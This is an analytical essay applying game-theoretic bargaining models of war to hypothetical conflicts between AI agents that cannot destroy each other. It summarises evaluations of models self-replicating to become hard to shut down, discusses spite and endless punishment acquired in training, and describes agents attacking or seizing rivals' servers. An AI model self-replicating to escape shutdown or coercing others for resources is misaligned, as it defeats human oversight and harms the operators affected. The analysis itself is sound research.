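# Does rational bargaining make conflict between indestructible AI agents pointless?

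## What is the bargaining theory of war, and what is an indestructible agent?

The bargaining theory of war, developed in political science and economics, treats war as a failed negotiation. Two sides want the same thing, such as a province, and can either agree on how to divide it or fight over it. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, showed in 1960 that such conflicts could be described as bargaining problems using game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose). The theory took its present shape when the political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why two sides would fight when both know that fighting is wasteful. Economists still start from his question, as Baliga and Sjöström (2024) do in *Causes of War*, a survey of the field.

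Fearon wrote about states, and a state can lose a war so badly that it stops existing. An AI agent, meaning a program that pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one, might be harder to destroy because it can have copies. If two such agents were competing for the same computing power and neither could destroy the other, it isn't obvious what a fight would achieve, though they might still fight.

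### Why a better deal should exist

Fearon thinks wars are puzzling even when leaders wanted them because they expected to gain more than they would lose. Historians commonly treat that expectation as enough to explain most wars. But if each side loses anything at all by fighting, both would have done better to accept the war's final result without the war. This is true even if the losses are small or the winner comes out ahead. The puzzle is what stopped the two sides from agreeing beforehand on a division that would have spared them losses they knew were coming.

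Several familiar explanations of war don't show why states would fight instead of settling. One is anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could punish an attack. Fearon accepts that under anarchy nobody prevents a war. But if war brings losses to whoever starts it, anarchy doesn't explain why anyone would start one.

In his model, the prize has a size of 1, and side A gets a share x, leaving 1 − x for side B. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Whoever wins, A loses an amount a from fighting and B loses an amount b, both in the same units as the prize.

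A's expected result from war is then p − a, and B's is 1 − p − b. A prefers a peaceful share x to war whenever x is more than p − a. B prefers its remainder, 1 − x, whenever that is more than 1 − p − b, which means x is less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer any division with x between p − a and p + b to fighting. This interval is called the bargaining range.

If A's probability of winning is p = 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1, war is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. These add up to 0.8, so war destroys 0.2 of a prize worth 1. Both sides do better than war under any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. If A gets 0.6, each side is 0.1 better off than if they had fought. The range is 0.2 wide, the sum of the two costs, because settling preserves what war would have destroyed.

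Changing the numbers moves the range around without closing it. If A is much stronger, with p = 0.8, the range runs from 0.7 to 0.9, so a lopsided balance of power should lead to a lopsided deal and not to a war. If fighting gets very cheap, with costs of 0.01 each, the range shrinks to the sliver between 0.59 and 0.61, but it's still there. (The costs a and b measure the damage against the value of the prize. Two sides that barely care about the prize have high costs in this sense, even if neither would get badly hurt.)

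The result needs three assumptions, none of which Fearon considers very demanding. First, p has one true value, and rational sides know this even when their estimates differ. Second, the prize is divisible. Third, neither side prefers to gamble, so each likes a sure half of the prize at least as much as a coin flip for all of it.

The assumption about gambling may not hold for AI agents. Suppose both sides value a share x at x squared, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. With p = 0.6 and costs of 0.1 each, war is still worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, but A now needs a share of about 0.71 to match that value, and B needs about 0.55. Those shares add up to more than 1, so there is no bargaining range. Fearon doubts that many leaders are like this, since a ruler who keeps taking such gambles can expect to lose his state eventually. An agent that no rival can eliminate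 doesn't face that danger, so this reason for expecting caution is weaker in its case. Whether it would like risk depends on what its developers trained into it, which the bargaining model doesn't cover.

### Three ways to miss the deal

If a better deal nearly always exists, anyone explaining a war has to show why the two sides missed it. Fearon allows three explanations.

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight and the other does not. It wouldn't cause a war on its own, because the sides could tell each other what they know. But each can get a better deal by bluffing, so neither has much reason to believe the other. House sales fall through this way when a buyer who would pay 310,000 says 290,000 is the limit, and a seller who would take 300,000 walks away.

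Ignorance about strength differs from ignorance about willingness to fight. Strength is how much a side can take by force, while willingness, or resolve, is how much loss it will accept rather than concede. Fearon illustrates the problem of strength with two people who can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. With even odds, the fight is worth $30 to each of them, and any split that gives each between $31 and $69 suits both better. If each is privately certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy both.

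Something like this happened before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were nearly sure that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had much better intelligence, and their government was willing to compromise. But it couldn't just announce that its army was better than the Russians supposed because, as Fearon points out, the Russians would have had no reason to believe it.

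A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides want fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Suppose no court can enforce a contract between a homeowner and a builder. The homeowner won't pay in advance and the builder won't start without an advance, so the leaking roof isn't repaired, though both would have gained from the job. Fearon explains wars fought to stop a rival's growth in the same way, since a rising state can't bind itself not to exploit its greater strength against its neighbours later.

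An indivisible stake is one that the sides cannot split, such as a late mother's dog that two siblings both want. Fearon finds indivisibility a less convincing explanation for war than the others, because the sibling who gets the dog can give up the car in return, or the two can take turns or draw lots. When rivals fail to make such an arrangement, he suspects that the obstacle is usually something else, often domestic politics.

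Disputes over sacred places can be harder cases than the dog. Baliga and Sjöström mention research on such disputes where each side will accept nothing but complete victory. If that's so, and no payment or exchange helps, then there is no settlement that both sides would prefer to war. Such a war is terrible, but it isn't a costly conflict in the sense that matters here, which is an outcome that every party likes less than some available settlement.

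### Equilibrium and the discount factor

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no side can gain by changing only its own. In one version of Fearon's model, A seizes a share and B either accepts this or goes to war. With the numbers above, A takes 0.7. That leaves B with 0.3, the same as it would get from war, so B has nothing to gain by fighting. If A took more, B would fight, and if A took less, it would give up part of the share it could have had without a war.

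Some equilibria rest on threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose B threatens to fight if A takes more than 0.55. If A believes this, its best choice is to take 0.55, and neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. But if A took 0.65 anyway, B would rather keep the remaining 0.35 than fight for an expected 0.3, so the threat is empty. A stricter standard, subgame perfection, rules out such threats. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if no side can gain by changing only its own strategy after any possible history, including histories that nobody expects to happen.

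The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much one unit received next period is worth today. If a period is a year and the discount factor is 0.9, a unit due next year is worth 0.9 now, and a unit every year forever, starting today, is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. At 0.5, the same stream is worth only 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing 0.1 every year forever, starting today, is as bad as losing 1 today, so small recurring losses matter a great deal to a patient agent, one whose discount factor is close to 1.

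Patience matters little if a war happens once and settles everything. Baliga and Sjöström's survey lists among its simplifications the assumption that war is a costly lottery that ends the game. A war between two agents that can't destroy each other isn't guaranteed to end the game.

### What counts as indestructible

An indestructible agent is one that its rival can neither eliminate nor permanently disarm, though it can still suffer losses. Whether an agent is indestructible depends on the rival. For example, a program that its own company can switch off at any moment would still be indestructible in a dispute with a competing program that cannot switch it off.

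A rival may be able to hurt the agent but do nothing more. For example, it can flood the agent's servers with traffic or corrupt its files, which harms the agent without gaining the rival anything. Nobody can then win the prize by force, so Fearon's p has no obvious meaning, and force works only as a way to put pressure on the other side.

Or the rival may be able to take resources from the agent, such as computing power, money or accounts. Something like p still applies here, because a fight can shift part of what the two are arguing over, but the loser survives and can try to take it back later.

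The key quantity in both situations is the disagreement payoff, which is what each side receives while there is no deal. In Fearon's war this is a single gamble, worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B in the worked example. For indestructible agents it's closer to an income, which fighting lowers for as long as it goes on.

The definition of an indestructible agent excludes agents that nobody can harm at all. Attacking such an agent would take some effort and change nothing, so neither side could use the threat of an attack in bargaining. The two kinds of agent are easy to confuse because "nobody can destroy it" sounds a lot like "it has nothing to lose", which is a far stronger claim.

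### How close present AI systems are

AI agents might become hard to destroy because a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are a file that can be copied many times. An operator can keep backups, run the agent from data centres in several countries, and restore it after an attack. To destroy the agent, a rival would have to find and erase every copy before anyone restored one. Backups protect less against disarmament. An agent restored from last week's copy has lost a week's work, and if its rival now holds its accounts and computing power, it may be intact but unable to do anything.

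Self-replication, in which a model sets up copies of itself without human help, would be a more dramatic route. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the skills this would take, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. On 11 tasks that involved obtaining weights and computing power, copying onto new machines and staying there, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were good at the early steps, such as getting money and computing power, but struggled with copying themselves and keeping their access afterwards. The tasks are simplified, and AISI judged the models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. It had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

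Those models are now at least a year old. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* describes a later experiment by the safety group Palisade Research, in which some models followed instructions to copy themselves to another computer on a controlled network with deliberate weaknesses. The most recent results come from the AI company Anthropic. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that small models could do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when combining them. Stronger models completed the whole sequence, again in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match that by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They add that such a replicator would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off, though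 it might spread slowly.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the Anthropic work, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also note that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would probably attract attention. Small models avoid much of that difficulty, but they would presumably be less capable in a conflict. None of these results demonstrates that an agent can survive a capable rival hunting for its copies, which is harder than making them. The indestructible agent is still hypothetical, though it is reasonable to think about it in advance.

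### Two meanings of "pointless"

Calling a conflict pointless can mean that a better deal for both sides existed, or that neither side had a reason of its own to fight. The failed house sale was pointless only in the first sense. Any price between 300,000 and 310,000 would have left both people better off. But the buyer had a good reason to hold out at 290,000, because a more desperate seller would have accepted it, and the buyer couldn't tell in advance which kind of seller this was.

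Fearon shows that, under his assumptions, there is always a deal that both sides would prefer to war. Every war is pointless in that sense, including those that leaders on both sides entered knowingly. Those leaders were not necessarily making a mistake, given what each knew and what each could trust the other to do. A better deal also exists for two indestructible agents that lose something by fighting, if they can divide what they want and neither is risk-seeking. Whether either has a reason to fight anyway depends first on what it could still gain by fighting.

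## What is left to gain from fighting a rival that cannot be destroyed?

### The case that nothing is left

In Fearon's model, a leader who starts a war is gambling on winning the whole prize for good. Two indestructible agents can't make that gamble, because if one drives the other off a set of servers today, the loser still exists tomorrow and can come back for them. Fighting uses up computing power and money on both sides but can't give either a final victory.

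Capable agents might also be able to predict how a fight would go. If both expect it to leave A with 60% of the disputed computing power and B with 40%, they can divide it that way at once and keep the resources the fight would have used up. If their predictions differ, they could test them without a full war. For example, they could make a binding agreement to divide all the computing power according to the result of a simulated war, or of a real fight over 1% of it.

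The same reasoning applies to weapons. If B could build a weapon that would destroy half of A's resources, it wouldn't need to, because the two can work out what that option is worth and give B a larger share from the start. In the most ambitious version, the agents end their rivalry by designing a joint successor that pursues a mix of both their goals. They build it where both can watch and transfer their resources to it gradually, so that neither gains by cheating partway through.

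The argument that rational bargaining makes conflict pointless is a good one for agents that know what a fight would do and can keep a promise. However, its conclusion is partly true by definition. If "rational" means always finding the deal that both sides prefer, then rational agents never fight, but we still don't know whether a given pair of agents will find that deal.

There is also a gap in the argument. The agents have to agree to the trial war, or to an exchange of information, before either can help them, and ignorance can spoil that agreement too. Suppose A has found a flaw in B's defences. A could use it to demand a larger share, but only by proving that the flaw exists, and B would then repair it. B could promise in advance to pay for whatever A can prove. But as soon as A shows interest in the offer, B learns that there is something to look for. Agents that know too little about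 each other to strike a bargain may also know too little to agree on how to inform each other. (This is a suspicion, and it takes a formal model to tell when it's right.)

Indestructible agents face a more basic difficulty in predicting how a fight will end, because neither can destroy the other. The fight may go on until one gives in or both agree to stop, so each agent has to predict its rival's decision, rather than who would survive a war to the finish. That decision depends in turn on what the rival expects the agent to do.

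### Fighting as a way of bargaining

Wagner (2000), in *Bargaining and War*, points out that nearly all human wars also end because the states agree to stop, while both could still fight. He concludes that war is part of bargaining, not an alternative to it. He thinks most explanations of war are mistaken because they treat it as the result of a choice the two sides make before it begins.

Wagner borrows the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's distinction between absolute war, which aims to disarm the enemy, and real war, which usually stops short of that. According to Wikisum's *Wagner*, a set of graduate-student notes on the article, the two sides in his model make offers while they fight, and each compares the latest offer with its prospects in a fight to the finish. Those prospects depend on what winning and losing are worth, how likely each is, the losses from a period of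 fighting, and how likely the loser is to be disarmed by a given date.

For two indestructible agents, that last probability is zero. The values of winning and losing no longer matter, because neither outcome can happen. What matters is how much each period of fighting harms each side and how long each will keep fighting. Wagner also compares limited fighting to an experiment that tests rival predictions about a war to the finish. Indestructible agents can't fight to the finish, but by fighting they can still learn how much damage each can do and how long the other will continue.

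An agent can also fight to lower its rival's disagreement payoff. Suppose A and B dispute a pool of computing power that is worth 1 per period once they agree on how to divide it. Until then, each uses 0.4 and the remaining 0.2 sits idle. Any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than this stalemate. If they evenly split the gain from agreeing, each gets 0.5.

Now A starts attacking B's servers, which lowers A's own payoff by 0.05 per period and B's by 0.2. While the attack lasts, A has 0.35 and B has 0.2. The bargaining range widens to run from 0.35 to 0.8, because a deal would now end more waste. But its midpoint has moved in A's favour, and an even split of the gain would give A 0.575.

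Whether A benefits from attacking depends on how long B holds out. Compared with taking 0.5 at once, A loses 0.15 in every period of fighting and gains 0.075 in every period after B concedes. With a discount factor of 0.9, A comes out ahead if B concedes after three periods and behind if B lasts for four. With a discount factor of 0.5, A comes out behind even if B concedes after one. A patient agent has more to gain from bullying here because it puts more weight on the better terms that come later.

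So A can have a reason to fight even though neither side can win. The fight would still be pointless in the sense that there was a better deal, in which B gave A 0.575 at the start and both avoided the damage. If B can foresee this, it's less clear why A would ever attack.

### Hurting a rival and taking from it

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter written during the Cold War, Schelling distinguishes taking what you want by brute force from using the power to hurt to make someone give it to you. Hurting people gains nothing directly. It works only if the victim expects more harm and believes that giving in will stop it. The power to hurt therefore works best when nobody has to use it, although Schelling adds that people often use some of it to show that they have it.

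Schelling gives the example of the Greeks and Turks on Cyprus, who for many years could hurt each other indefinitely. Neither side could quite take or hold what it wanted by force, or protect itself from the other's violence. This is close to a conflict between indestructible agents. In Algeria, the French troops kept trying to turn the war into a contest of strength, but Schelling thinks it was really a contest over which side would first find the pain unendurable. Nuclear weapons put the great powers in a partly similar position, since each could devastate the other without first defeating its army.

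An AI agent that floods a rival's servers with traffic is using the power to hurt. If it takes over the servers and runs its own programs on them, it's using brute force. The difference matters because seizure can benefit the attacker even if the rival never gives in. Suppose agent A spends 0.3 to capture machines from agent B that are worth 0.1 per period. With a discount factor of 0.9, A comes out ahead if it can hold them for four periods, whatever B does. But both would do better if B lent A the machines for those four periods without a fight.

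Brute force only works for getting things that don't require the other side's help. A can capture a machine, but if it wants B to reveal a password or do some work, it has to give B a reason. A can also use force to get something to bargain with. Schelling notes that a country that couldn't readily take the territory it wanted could take something else and trade it, and A could do the same with a captured server.

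A threat works only if its target has something to lose. A driver who hogs the road relies on other drivers caring about their cars, and Schelling observes that this "will not work against an unmanned vehicle", though a bulldozer can still push the vehicle aside. Suppose an agent restores any damaged file within a second and runs on so many machines that flooding a few makes no difference. Nobody can coerce it by threatening damage, so a rival that wants its computing power has to take it. If the agent minds losing that computing power, the rival can harm it after all, and the threat of seizure works like any other threat. An agent that nobody could harm would have to be indifferent to losing everything it holds.

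An agent that runs as ten thousand copies might regard the loss of a few hundred as an inefficiency, even if each copy tried hard to protect itself. Schelling makes a similar point about the German bombing of London in 1940. The bombs were meant to terrify the people living there, but he says that for Churchill, who was deciding for the whole country, they were a cause of inefficiency, because they made people late for work or afraid to go.

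### When a fight isn't costly to the agents

All of this assumes that the agents dislike their own losses from fighting more than they enjoy their rival's losses, which may not hold. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* examines why very capable AI systems might fight, starting with conflicts where another deal would have been better for everyone. It assumes that the agents maximise expected utility, meaning that each picks whatever it believes will turn out best for it on average.

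Clifton's list of causes keeps Fearon's private information and commitment problems and adds miscoordination. For example, two agents might each commit to a demand without knowing what the other has done, and the demands might add up to more than is available. Fearon has no such category because he assumes that rivals will settle on a good equilibrium if one exists. Clifton mostly leaves out indivisible stakes because he doesn't count wars over them as costly conflicts. He argues informally that the list is complete, apart from a few cases he finds implausible. None of the causes on it depends on the power to destroy a rival, so the list applies unchanged to indestructible agents.

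Clifton also describes purely spiteful agents, which behave as though their goal were to make their rivals as badly off as possible. Whatever a rival gains from a settlement is a loss to the spiteful agent, so the two can't both prefer the settlement to fighting. Schelling had made the same point about people. If each side's greatest delight were the other's pain, the two sides "would just proceed to hurt" one another, with nothing to bargain about.

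An unforgiving agent would rather punish its rival forever than accept any settlement except the one it prefers. A more flexible rival could still end the conflict by giving it exactly what it wants. But if two unforgiving agents want different settlements, they will go on punishing each other. Human feuds tend to end because the people involved die, but a feud between indestructible agents may literally last forever.

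Clifton thinks both extremes are quite unlikely. Milder versions seem more plausible, and they narrow the bargaining range. In the example from Fearon's model, with p = 0.6 and costs of 0.1 each, the range was 0.5 to 0.7. Suppose each side now counts every unit its rival receives as half a unit lost to itself. War still costs A 0.1, but A counts B's loss of 0.1 as a gain of 0.05. A will now accept no less than about 0.57, and B won't let A have more than about 0.63.

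The range has a width of (a + b)(1 − s)/(1 + s), where a and b are the two sides' costs of war and s, which is at most 1, is the weight each side puts on its rival's losses. The width is the original 0.2 when s = 0 and less than 0.07 when s = 0.5. When s = 1, each side cares as much about a loss to its rival as about an equal gain to itself, and the range shrinks to a single peaceful division, which gives A exactly 0.6.

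Agents with a narrow bargaining range can still make peace, but they have less room for error. If B slightly misjudges A's strength and offers 0.55, A will accept if it has no spite but fight if it is mildly spiteful.

### How training could make agents spiteful

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if it is motivated to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself, at least under some conditions. They worry about training that keeps whichever agent scores highest against its opponents. Such training could reward harm as much as skill, because an agent can come first either by doing well or by making everyone else do badly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists the same danger when developers select systems for their performance relative to other agents.

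*Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) uses an economic model to study this pressure in a small population whose members are randomly paired. Each pair has a prize worth 1 and a fixed proposal for dividing it. A player can accept its share or fight, and its chance of winning a fight depends on its strength and how much it spends. A strategy spreads when it earns more than the alternatives in the same population, for example because others imitate it.

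If two equally strong players care only about their own earnings, each spends a quarter of the prize in a fight and wins half the time. A fight is then worth 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 to each, so they accept any share of at least a quarter. Evolution makes them more demanding, so in a population of four they reject anything below a third. In a population of two they reject anything below half, even though each would spend half the prize on fighting and earn nothing on average. A player that rejects 0.45 and fights is 0.45 worse off on average, but its rival is 0.55 worse off, so the player's relative position improves.

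With only two players, the only peaceful division left is the one that matches each side's chance of winning. The range shrinks to the same point when s = 1, and for the same reason, since doing better than your only rival means maximising the difference between your result and theirs. The effect fades as the population grows, because a player who ruins one rival gains nothing on the others. *Evolutionary determinants of war* is about countries, so it applies to AI training only by analogy. If the analogy holds, training two agents head-to-head would be riskier than ranking one agent among thousands. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025), an evolutionary model of a game in which one player proposes a split and the other can refuse it, also finds that spite becomes rarer in larger populations when selection is strong.

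An agent can also acquire spite in other ways. Macé and colleagues suggest that it could pick up vengefulness from imitating people who retaliate when it does them no good. Training could also reward spite, because an opponent that expects a damaging fight gives way. Their most interesting case for indestructible agents is the threat of endless punishment. If agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a defector forever, no agent defects during training, so none carries out the punishment. Training therefore never corrects the punishment for being too harsh, and people may deploy the agents without noticing that they are unforgiving.

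The evidence that current models behave spitefully is slight. *neuralFOMO* (2025) includes a transcript in which Alibaba's language model Qwen-3-30B starts a game cooperatively, then gives up four of its own points to reduce its opponent's score after the opponent makes an aggressive move. One transcript can't establish a lasting preference or whether training on relative performance contributed to the behavior. An agent without spite might also punish an aggressive opponent to deter further aggression.

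This ambiguity makes spite hard to remove. Macé and colleagues propose selecting agents on their absolute scores and replacing some of the purely competitive games in training, but they still want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes. They acknowledge that rivals might offer worse deals to an agent known to have little spite, but expect this effect to be small because rivals may not know how spiteful an agent is and may already have fixed their demands.

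## Why might fully informed agents still hurt each other?

When agent A attacked B's servers to get a better deal, the attack benefited A only if B gave in within a few periods. If both agents had known in advance when B would give in, B could have conceded at once and spared them the damage. In the best-known model of bargaining, fully informed sides don't waste time fighting, but that result depends on their having no way to hurt each other between offers. It changes once they can.

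### Bargaining without the power to hurt

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the alternating-offers model in 1982. Two sides, A and B, want to divide an income of 1 per period. A proposes a division, and B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, neither gets anything that period, and B makes the next proposal. Once one side accepts, each receives its agreed share every period from then on. Both know everything about the situation, including how patient the other is.

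Suppose A and B both have a discount factor of 0.98, and let x be the proposer's share. If B refuses A's offer, B becomes the proposer and gets x one period later, which is worth 0.98x now. A therefore has to offer B 0.98x and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − 0.98x, which makes x 1/1.98, or about 0.505. B accepts the other 0.495 immediately. A gets slightly more because A proposes first.

Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame perfect equilibrium. Differences in patience change the shares but cause no delay. If B's discount factor were 0.96, A would get about 0.68, because B would lose more by waiting. *Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2022) also found in an experiment that patience gives people bargaining power.

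B can't do better by threatening to refuse anything below 0.6. As Busch and Wen (1995) explain in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, accepting an offer ends the game, so nobody can punish B for accepting too little. B will therefore take any offer at least as good as what it would get by refusing, and A knows this.

Busch and Wen also prove that the sides still agree immediately if they receive some income while they disagree, as long as the amounts are fixed in advance and never add up to more than a deal would give them. The amounts can vary from period to period. So if a war did its damage on a fixed timetable, two informed sides would settle before it began. Fighting becomes possible when the damage depends on what each side chooses to do after a refusal.

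### A strike that both sides saw coming

*Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents* (Fernandez and Glazer, 1991) models a union and a firm that take turns proposing a wage. Until they agree, the union decides in each period whether to strike. If it doesn't, its members work for the old wage. Both sides are rational and fully informed, yet in some equilibria the union strikes for several periods before they reach a deal. Hans Haller and Steinar Holden published a similar result in 1990.

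Suppose the firm earns 1 per week when its staff are working, and the old wage bill is 0.5. If everyone expects the union never to strike, the firm has no reason to pay more than 0.5. If everyone expects the union to strike whenever the firm refuses a union offer, the firm will agree to pay about 0.75. Both are equilibria, and neither involves a strike.

The two sides could instead expect a ten-week strike followed by a wage of 0.65. They also expect that if the union goes back to work early, it will get only 0.5, and that if the firm makes a serious offer early, it will end up paying 0.75. With a weekly discount factor of 0.98, income that starts in ten weeks is worth about 82% as much as income that starts now, so waiting out the strike is worth 0.53 to the union and 0.29 to the firm. Ending it early would get the union 0.5 or the firm 0.25, so neither does, though both would have preferred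 to agree on 0.65 on the first day.

### A war that nobody can win

Fernandez and Glazer suggested that their result had implications for wars. In *The Power to Hurt*, Slantchev (2003) developed a model in which each side can hurt the other. He made its assumptions as favourable to peace as he could. Both sides are fully informed, both prefer peace to any kind of fighting, and attacking brings no direct gain. Neither side can eliminate or disarm the other, so the model describes two indestructible agents rather well, although he wrote it about states.

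Suppose A and B share an income of 1 per period, and each gets 0.5. They take turns proposing a new division. After a refusal, each decides whether to attack. Both get 0.5 for that period if neither attacks, and 0 if either does. (Slantchev allows for milder damage, but zeros keep the arithmetic simple.) Both discount factors are 0.98, so the current period counts for 2% of the total and all later periods for 98%. Values below are averages per period, so a value of 0.5 is as good as receiving 0.5 in every period forever.

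If neither side ever expects an attack, both keep 0.5. Neither can get more, because the other can refuse and carry on as before. This peaceful equilibrium always exists.

There is also an equilibrium in which A gets only about a quarter. It rests on three expectations:

- If A refuses an offer, B attacks for one period.
- If B refuses an offer that gives it too little, nobody attacks.
- If B departs from its part in any way, both return to 0.5 each for good.

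When B proposes, it offers A 0.2475. A gains nothing by refusing, because it would get nothing this period and then 0.2525 as the next proposer, which is worth 0.98 × 0.2525 = 0.2475 now. When A proposes, it asks for 0.2525. If it asked for more, B would refuse, A would have one quiet period at 0.5, and B would then offer it 0.2475. Together these are worth 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.2475 = 0.2525, the same as A gets by asking for 0.2525 now.

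Carrying out the threat must also be worthwhile for B. If B attacks, it gives up the 0.5 it could have had in that period but gets 0.7475 from the next period on, which is worth about 0.73 now. B therefore attacks, since it would otherwise get 0.5 forever. B also loses by asking for even more or by turning down the 0.7475 that A offers, since either would return it to at most 0.5.

When the two sides are equally patient, Slantchev's formula for a proposer's lowest share is v + (s − v)/(1 + δ), where s is its share of the status quo, v is the most it can secure in a period when its rival is attacking, and δ is the discount factor. With s = 0.5, v = 0 and δ = 0.98, the lowest share is 0.5/1.98 = 0.2525. (The union's wage of 0.75 comes from the same calculation, because the firm keeps the remaining quarter.) A can hold B to the same low share by the same method.

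### Thirty periods of fighting

Suppose A and B both expect to fight for 30 periods and then split the income equally. In each fighting period, the proposer demands everything, the other refuses, and both attack. Both expect that whichever agent departs from this plan will be held to its low share from then on.

Fighting pays nothing, so at the start the plan is worth 0.5 × 0.98³⁰ to each side, or about 0.273. It's worth more with each period that passes, because the settlement gets closer. The first period is therefore when an agent is most tempted to depart from the plan, and these are the ways it could do so:

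- It could make a reasonable offer when it is supposed to demand everything. Its rival would then hold out for the low-share settlement, which gives the proposer at most 0.2525.
- It could accept the rival's demand for everything, and get 0.
- It could hold its fire. The rival is attacking anyway, so it would still get 0 this period, and then at most 0.2525 from the next. That's worth no more than 0.2475 now.

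When it is time to settle, a proposer that asked for more than half would get 0.2525 instead of 0.5, and a responder that refused half would get 0.2475. So neither agent can gain by deviating once, at any point. In a game like this, that implies that neither can gain by deviating several times.

The 30-period fight is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium. Each side ends up with 0.273 when it could have had 0.5, a loss of about 45%. A fight before an equal split can last at most 33 periods. With 34 periods, the plan would be worth just under 0.252, and the first proposer would do better to give in at once.

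A and B both know when the fight will end and on what terms. They keep fighting because each believes that trying to stop early would leave it worse off than continuing. To an outsider, this would look like a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up, but neither A nor B is waiting to learn anything.

The fight is therefore pointless only in the sense that both would have preferred the same equal split on the first day.

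AI agents can exchange offers quickly, but Slantchev notes that faster offers don't remove the problem, because each round of fighting also does less harm when periods are shorter. Suppose a period is one day, so the longest fight lasts 33 days. If the agents made ten offers a day and cared about the future as much as before, the discount factor for each shorter period would be about 0.998, and the longest fight would last 342 periods, or about 34 days.

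### Being hard to hurt and being able to hurt

Slantchev argues that a side's ability to bear costs determines the worst settlement it might have to accept, while its ability to impose costs determines the best settlement it can hope for.

If A hardens its systems so that B's attacks leave it with 0.3 per period instead of nothing, A's lowest share as proposer rises from 0.25 to 0.3 + 0.2/1.98, or about 0.40. A's highest share stays at about 0.75, because that depends on how badly A can hurt B. If neither agent could hurt the other, v would equal s for both, and the only settlement would be 0.5 each.

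Slantchev thinks that states often stop fighting when they lose the power to hurt, even if they still have an army. The French held Verdun in 1916 despite about 400,000 casualties, but in 1940 they surrendered Paris after about 90,000 of their soldiers had been killed and 250,000 wounded. He argues that they surrendered because the Germans had wrecked the French army's ability to do serious damage. An indestructible agent never permanently loses that ability, so its wars may not be able to end this way.

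Slantchev's longer examples are Japan in 1945 and the Vietnam War. By the summer of 1945, few Japanese leaders expected to win, but many hoped that heavy American losses in an invasion would get Japan better terms. In his reading, they gave up this hope mainly because the Soviet Union entered the war and quickly defeated Japan's army in Manchuria. In Vietnam, both governments believed that stopping first would leave them with a worse settlement, the same expectation that keeps the fight going in the model.

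These cases make the mechanism more believable, but they don't isolate it. The Japanese leaders changed their minds because they learned they had overestimated their own strength, whereas the agents in the model are fully informed from the start. Slantchev acknowledges this and offers both cases only as illustrations.

### How much the result proves

Slantchev's model shows that fully informed sides can fight, but it doesn't predict how often they would. Under the same assumptions, the two sides could also keep 0.5 each from the first day, fight for 12 periods, or fight off and on. Slantchev admits that so many equilibria make the model hard to test, and says he aimed to establish a logical possibility.

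Fighting also requires patience. With a discount factor of 0.75, at most one period of fighting can come before an equal split, and with 0.6 there can't be any. Very impatient agents would rather take a poor deal now than wait for a better one. But an AI agent that expects to survive indefinitely has more reason to be patient than a government facing an election, so we can't rely much on impatience to prevent fighting between AI agents.

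Even patient agents that can harm each other may have only one equilibrium. Busch and Wen compare two games in which each side can exploit the other during a disagreement. In the first, the exploiter gains 0.6 and the victim loses 0.2. The exploiter can compensate the victim and still come out ahead, so the two can behave differently depending on what has happened before, which makes good and bad settlements possible. In the second, the exploiter gains 0.9 and the victim loses 1.1, so the exploiter's gain is too small to compensate the victim. Both sides then do the same thing in every disagreement, and the only equilibrium is immediate agreement.

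The agents' expectations are the hardest thing to justify. It's unclear why B would respond to an offer of peace by insisting on three quarters of the income. Slantchev suggests that in real wars, a side that offers to stop may look weak, so its enemy asks for more. That's plausible when the enemy doesn't know how strong the other side is, but fully informed agents can't learn anything about each other's strength from a peace offer. They could still have these expectations, perhaps from training, but the model doesn't explain where they would come from.

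Economists later found mistakes in some of the formulas. Wilko Bolt showed in 1995 that one of Fernandez and Glazer's equilibria fails when the firm is less patient than the union. In that case, the firm would rather make an offer the union is sure to refuse, and pay the old wage for another period, than settle immediately on bad terms. Slantchev allowed for this by using a different formula for the less patient side. But in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model with Different Time Preferences* (2006), Houba and Wen showed that the less patient side can do even worse than his formula allows. In one of their examples, a side with a discount factor of 0.8 faces a rival with 0.95. Slantchev's formula puts the less patient side's lowest share at about 0.28, but they construct an equilibrium in which it gets about 0.14.

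The 30-period fight doesn't depend on the disputed formula because A and B are equally patient. Houba and Wen (2007), in *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model*, confirm the lowest share used here for that case. Where the correction applies, it makes the threat against the less patient side more severe, which leaves more room for fighting.

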